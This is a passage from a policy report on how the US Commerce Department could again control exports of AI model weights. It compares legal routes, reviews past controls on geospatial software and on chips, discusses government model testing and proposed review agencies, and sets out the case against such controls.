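The choice of fallback depends on what the company is preparing for. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available in June, so a customer could switch to another model from the same provider. That would not help if a later order covered all of a developer's models. A second American provider reduces this risk. An open-weight model on the company's own computers reduces it further, because no provider can switch it off and the EAR usually do not apply to published weights. However, the open model may be weaker, and the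 company will have to maintain it.

Companies also need to test a replacement model before an emergency. A bank may have promised customers that it uses only approved models, or may have checked its software's answers against only one model. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider such commitments, and any limits on where their data can go, before rerouting work. Customers had no warning in June 2026, so only those that had already done these checks could have switched the same evening with much confidence in the result.

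## How a new entry could be written and kept current

BIS removed 4E091 in November 2026 without replacing it. To control model weights again, it would have to choose a legal route, describe the models it wants to control, and keep that description current. BIS has some relevant experience: it once wrote a temporary entry for a type of AI software, and it has revised its limits on AI chips several times since 2022.

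### Four legal routes

BIS created 4E091 by amending the CCL in a rule that took effect two days before publication (BIS, 2025). It could add a new entry the same way or in three other ways.

| Route | Who decides | Must the public be consulted first? | How long the control lasts | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment of the CCL | BIS | No | Until BIS removes it | Every exporter |
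| Emerging-technology process | Several departments, led by the President | Yes | No fixed limit | Every exporter |
| Temporary 0Y521 entry | Commerce, if Defense and State agree | No | One year, with extensions | Every exporter |
| Is-informed letter | BIS | No | Until BIS withdraws it | The company that receives it |

BIS can combine these routes. It could stop one company's exports by letter, extend the control to all developers with a temporary entry, and then write a permanent one.

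### The emerging-technology process

Section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code requires the President to lead the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments in a regular process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies." A technology qualifies if it is essential to national security and is not already on a list of "critical technologies" that the government controls in other ways.

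That list includes items on the CCL that BIS controls for regional stability, as it did with 4E091. The entry was still formally on the CCL in June 2026, when Commerce relied on § 4817 in its letter to Anthropic. If the company's models were large enough to fall under 4E091, their weights arguably could not have qualified as an emerging technology then. This obstacle no longer existed once BIS removed the entry.

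The departments must draw on public information, intelligence, reviews of foreign investment, and advice from outside committees. They must also consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would keep it from spreading abroad. The process must include public notice and a comment period.

For model weights, the first and third of these points would weigh against a new entry, because Chinese developers publish models that are only months behind the best American ones. The departments could still add one, since they only have to consider these points.

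Once a technology has been identified, Commerce must impose appropriate controls on it. At a minimum, it must require a license for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo, so exports to China would need one. It does not have to require a license when a company sells a finished product that it generally offers to its customers. Commerce could therefore let a developer sell a standard model to a shipping company in Chile without a license.

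Commerce cannot use this power to restrict the "informational materials" that IEEPA protects, so the same objection about a model's answers would apply under either law.

The State Department must also propose the control to the relevant international group. If the group does not adopt it within three years, the responsible agency can decide whether to keep it as a US-only control.

This route has been slow. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place* describes a report by a US-China commission that criticized Commerce for not carrying out the 2018 law. Commerce had asked for comments on emerging technologies in January 2019 and on foundational ones in August 2020, but done nothing further.

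The four members of Congress who wrote to Commerce in June 2026 asked whether it would follow this process if it wanted to apply the same control to other developers. Their letter cites § 4817(b)(2), but the comment requirement is in § 4817(a)(2)(C).

### The temporary 0Y521 series

BIS created a faster route, the 0Y521 series, in its *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2012). The "Y" stands for the product group, so software goes under 0D521 and technology under 0E521.

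The eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability* contains the current rules. Commerce must find, with the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, that an item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify a control. The item becomes EAR99 after a year unless BIS extends the classification or moves the item to another entry.

BIS can extend it twice, for a year each time, if the government has proposed the control to the relevant international group. After three years, BIS can extend it only if the under secretary who runs the agency finds that this is in the national interest.

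Mayer Brown suggests using the 0Y521 series for AI models. The firm argues that once BIS knows which technical features worry it, a 0Y521 entry would give all developers a common understanding of the threshold. This would be a clear improvement on private letters because the entry would be public, apply to every developer, and expire if BIS did nothing. BIS can describe an item by model number or in broader terms, so an entry could name a single product or set a threshold for all products.

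A temporary entry would be stricter than 4E091 in some ways. If BIS again treated weights as technology, the entry would be 0E521, and the deemed export rule would apply. BIS exempted many foreign employees from 4E091, but § 742.6 has no such exemption for 0Y521 items. An American developer would need a license to give an Indian engineer in San Francisco access to the weights, but not a British engineer, because the license requirement does not cover Australia, Canada or the United Kingdom.

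BIS has also allowed only one license exception for items in this series, for the US government. A French company with a secure data center could have received 4E091 weights under License Exception AIA, but under a 0Y521 entry its supplier would have to apply for a license. BIS would review applications case by case, asking whether the export could upset a region's military balance.

### The satellite imagery entry

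BIS has used the series for AI once. *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) created entry 0D521 No. 1, effective January 6, 2020. Exporters needed a license to send the software anywhere except Canada.

The entry covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI model often used for images, to analyze geospatial imagery and point clouds (sets of points that map a surface). The software also had to do all of the following:

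1. Give the user a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect examples of what to look for and what to ignore.
2. Adjust the examples of the wanted object to a common scale, color and rotation.
3. Train the network to detect the object from both kinds of example.
4. Use the trained network to find the object in new images by matching its rotational pattern.

The entry was very narrow. It did not cover programs that did the same work without a graphical interface, or programs that trained other types of network, such as transformers. It also did not mention the trained network itself, so it was no precedent for controlling weights.

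The entry may be worded narrowly because BIS wrote it with one product in mind. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Amends Regulations Governing Export and Reexport of Geospatial Imaging Software* (2020), the software was apparently EAR99 until someone asked the government to rule on its classification or on which agency had jurisdiction.

In *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control* (2020), the law firm Akin Gump stressed that the control was separate from the emerging-technology controls BIS was then studying. But two years later, BIS called the software an emerging technology and said the entry was consistent with the 2018 law on such technologies.

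BIS extended the entry twice, in January 2021 and again in January 2022, the second time until January 6, 2023. The US government had proposed the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement within the first year, but BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) explains that the group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time for the proposal in 2021.

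BIS does not appear to have extended the software's classification again. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still lists the software, with January 6, 2023 as the date it becomes EAR99. CustomsMobile's June 2026 copy of the table, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, shows no amendment since January 2022. The software has therefore presumably been EAR99 since January 2023, unless another entry describes it. The classification of the only other item in the table, an epoxy that hides components from X-ray imaging, reached its expiry date in 2016.

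The expiry date kept an outdated control from staying in force indefinitely. But BIS left the technical description unchanged for all three years, even though AI changed a great deal, and it seems to have let the entry lapse without publicly deciding whether the software still mattered.

### Chip thresholds since 2022

The chip entries are a better test of whether BIS can keep a numerical threshold current. In October 2022 BIS began to control chips that exceeded both a processing performance of 4,800 and a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its processing performance is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

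A chip needed a license only if it reached both limits. Within weeks, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second.

BIS closed this gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 17, 2023. The rule dropped the 2022 limit on data exchange and added a measure called "performance density", which is a chip's total processing performance divided by its die area in square millimeters. This was meant to stop buyers from getting the same computing power from a larger number of small chips. BIS controls chips with a performance above 1,600 if their density is at least 5.92. For example, a chip with a performance of 2,000 on a die of 300 square millimeters has a density of 6.7, so it needs a license even though its performance is well below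 4,800.

BIS also set a lower tier for chips with performance of at least 2,400 and density of at least 1.6, or performance of at least 1,600 and density of at least 3.2. Nvidia then designed the H20, which narrowly missed meeting either pair of thresholds.

| Nvidia chip | Processing performance | Data exchange (GB/s) | Performance density | 2022 limits | 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
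| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, though the thresholds had not changed. The government began granting licenses a few months later. In January 2026 BIS added another set of limits, for reviewing license applications. Chips with performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second still needed a license, but BIS agreed to consider some sales of them to China case by case.

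BIS can maintain a numerical threshold, but only by revising it often and sometimes overriding it with letters to individual companies. A threshold should be easier to maintain for chips than for models, because a chip's specifications are fixed once it leaves the factory and anyone can test them, while a developer can change a model's training in weeks. But Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit the limits because it wanted to keep selling to a large market. Developers of closed models rarely sell their weights, so they have less reason to design a model around a limit.

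### Choosing a threshold and an expiry date

BIS has to decide whether the compute threshold should move, even if it uses training compute only to pick models for testing and uses the test results to decide which weights need a license. A threshold tied to the leading model would make each developer's obligations depend on what its rivals train. A fixed threshold with an expiry date seems better, because developers would know the rule and BIS would have to reconsider it regularly.

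Suppose BIS published a 0E521 entry on March 1, 2027, covering the unpublished weights of any model that completes The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, in at least five of ten attempts. The entry would expire on March 1, 2028, but two extensions could keep it in force until March 1, 2030. At UK AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, cyber capabilities would grow about 200-fold over those three years, so the entry would probably cover ordinary models by the end.

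BIS should therefore rewrite the test each time it renews the entry. The regulations do not make clear whether a rewritten description would count as a new item and get its own three years. To extend the entry, the government would also have to propose the control to a group such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. Wassenaar works by consensus and includes Russia, so it might well refuse the proposal, but the extension requires only that the government make it.

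BIS could also follow the example of the chip rules and change how it reviews license applications while leaving the entry alone. Each model's classification would stay the same, and BIS could become more lenient as equally capable models became common. Developers would still have to apply for licenses, however, which takes time even when BIS approves nearly every application.

An entry on the CCL describes items, so it applies to models and not to developers. The alternative is to give certain companies duties that cover everything they make. Those companies would have to report models that a compute threshold would miss, such as a small model distilled from a much larger one, but the duties would not apply to a new company that nobody had thought to include.

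So far the government has pursued this approach only through voluntary promises. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan at the end of September 2026. The plan focuses on independent audits and internal controls, and leaves the industry to regulate itself.

### Voluntary testing under the June 2 order

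The government already has a process for identifying the most capable models, though not for export control. The White House's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up its classified cyber benchmark and voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government 30 days of early access and help choose the trusted partners that receive the model next.

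The 30 days were a compromise. According to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. The final order also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the agencies must consult, but through Commerce's standards institute rather than BIS.

A developer does not need an export license just because its model is "covered". But the order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing does not limit Commerce's powers under other laws, so it did not prevent the letter to Anthropic ten days later.

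Some companies took part before the framework was ready. Hale (2026) reported on June 24 in *We hope to sign the agreement soon* that OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models for review, and that the White House was pressing Meta to join. The framework met its August 1 deadline, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. No public version appears to have come out since.

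BIS could use the results of this testing to decide which models to control, since the testers see a model before its release. But developers cooperate voluntarily, and they might stop if cooperating could lead directly to a license requirement.

### Who should run the tests

The Federation of American Scientists objects that under the June order the National Security Agency both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, with the agencies still making the final decision. These centers have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. However, they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency, so they would be less independent of the government than of the companies.

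Rasser wants Congress to create a separate review agency, with CAISI as its technical core. CAISI has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024. Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped center would cost about $84 million a year. Critics consider CAISI too politicized to be a credible regulator, because the Commerce Secretary can dismiss its leaders at will. Rasser accepts this criticism of the center as it exists, but sees it as a reason for Congress to guarantee the new agency fixed leadership terms and protected funding in law.

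A test-based entry on the CCL would need some such body, because exporters would have an interest in low scores.

### Rasser's graduated remedies

Rasser's agency would review new models for 30 days before release. In an emergency, it would conduct a 72-hour review of the specific claim, then issue a temporary order and a written decision within 30 days. The remedy would depend on the problem. Orders would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines, and Congress would have to reauthorize the system periodically.

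| What the agency finds | What it could require |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who misuse the model | Conditions on release, narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk capability with safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and fixes |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

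In June 2026, Anthropic's account of the problem with Fable 5 would have put the problem in the first row, while the government's account would have put it in the third or fourth. A list of remedies would not have settled that dispute, but an independent check of the evidence might have. Rasser's procedure would not necessarily have been faster, because the actual restrictions lasted 18 days and the agency would have had 30 days to decide. The procedure's main benefits would have been a narrower first response and written reasons.

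Most of these remedies suit a model that the developer runs itself, and would not work reliably once the developer had sent the weights to Chile. The agency would therefore complement an entry for weights but could not fully replace it. Its mandatory review would also raise free-speech questions if it delayed the publication of open weights.

Rasser's plan would need a new law. The pending *Remote Access Security Act* is narrower. It would extend Commerce's powers to remote access, but it lists no models and sets no threshold.

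### The case against controlling models

Truth on the Market's *You Can't Export-Control the Future* argues that AI is becoming less like uranium and more like malware, which is hard to contain and easy to adapt. It predicts that denying adversaries chips or models will matter less over time as open-weight models keep improving and software gets better at combining several models. It recommends that the government focus instead on making the places where people use AI, such as cloud services and APIs, harder to misuse. It also supports spreading open-source tools for defense, and warns that policies presented as national security can end up protecting established companies.

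The comparison with malware fits models that anyone can download, but it fits the best closed models less well, since only a few companies have their weights. Monitoring an API also does nothing about someone who runs the weights privately. So for closed models, the argument is stronger against restricting remote access than against restricting exports of weights.

Another consideration is how many exports a new entry would stop. BIS usually cannot control published weights, so an entry would mainly affect developers that want to install closed models in customers' data centers abroad. It might also give companies a legal reason to improve their security, but the license requirement itself would not stop theft, because thieves would not apply for a license.

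Under § 4817, the government would have to consider much of this before imposing a control. BIS could avoid that process by amending the list directly, as it did in January 2025. This would add an entry much sooner, but the next administration could remove it just as quickly.
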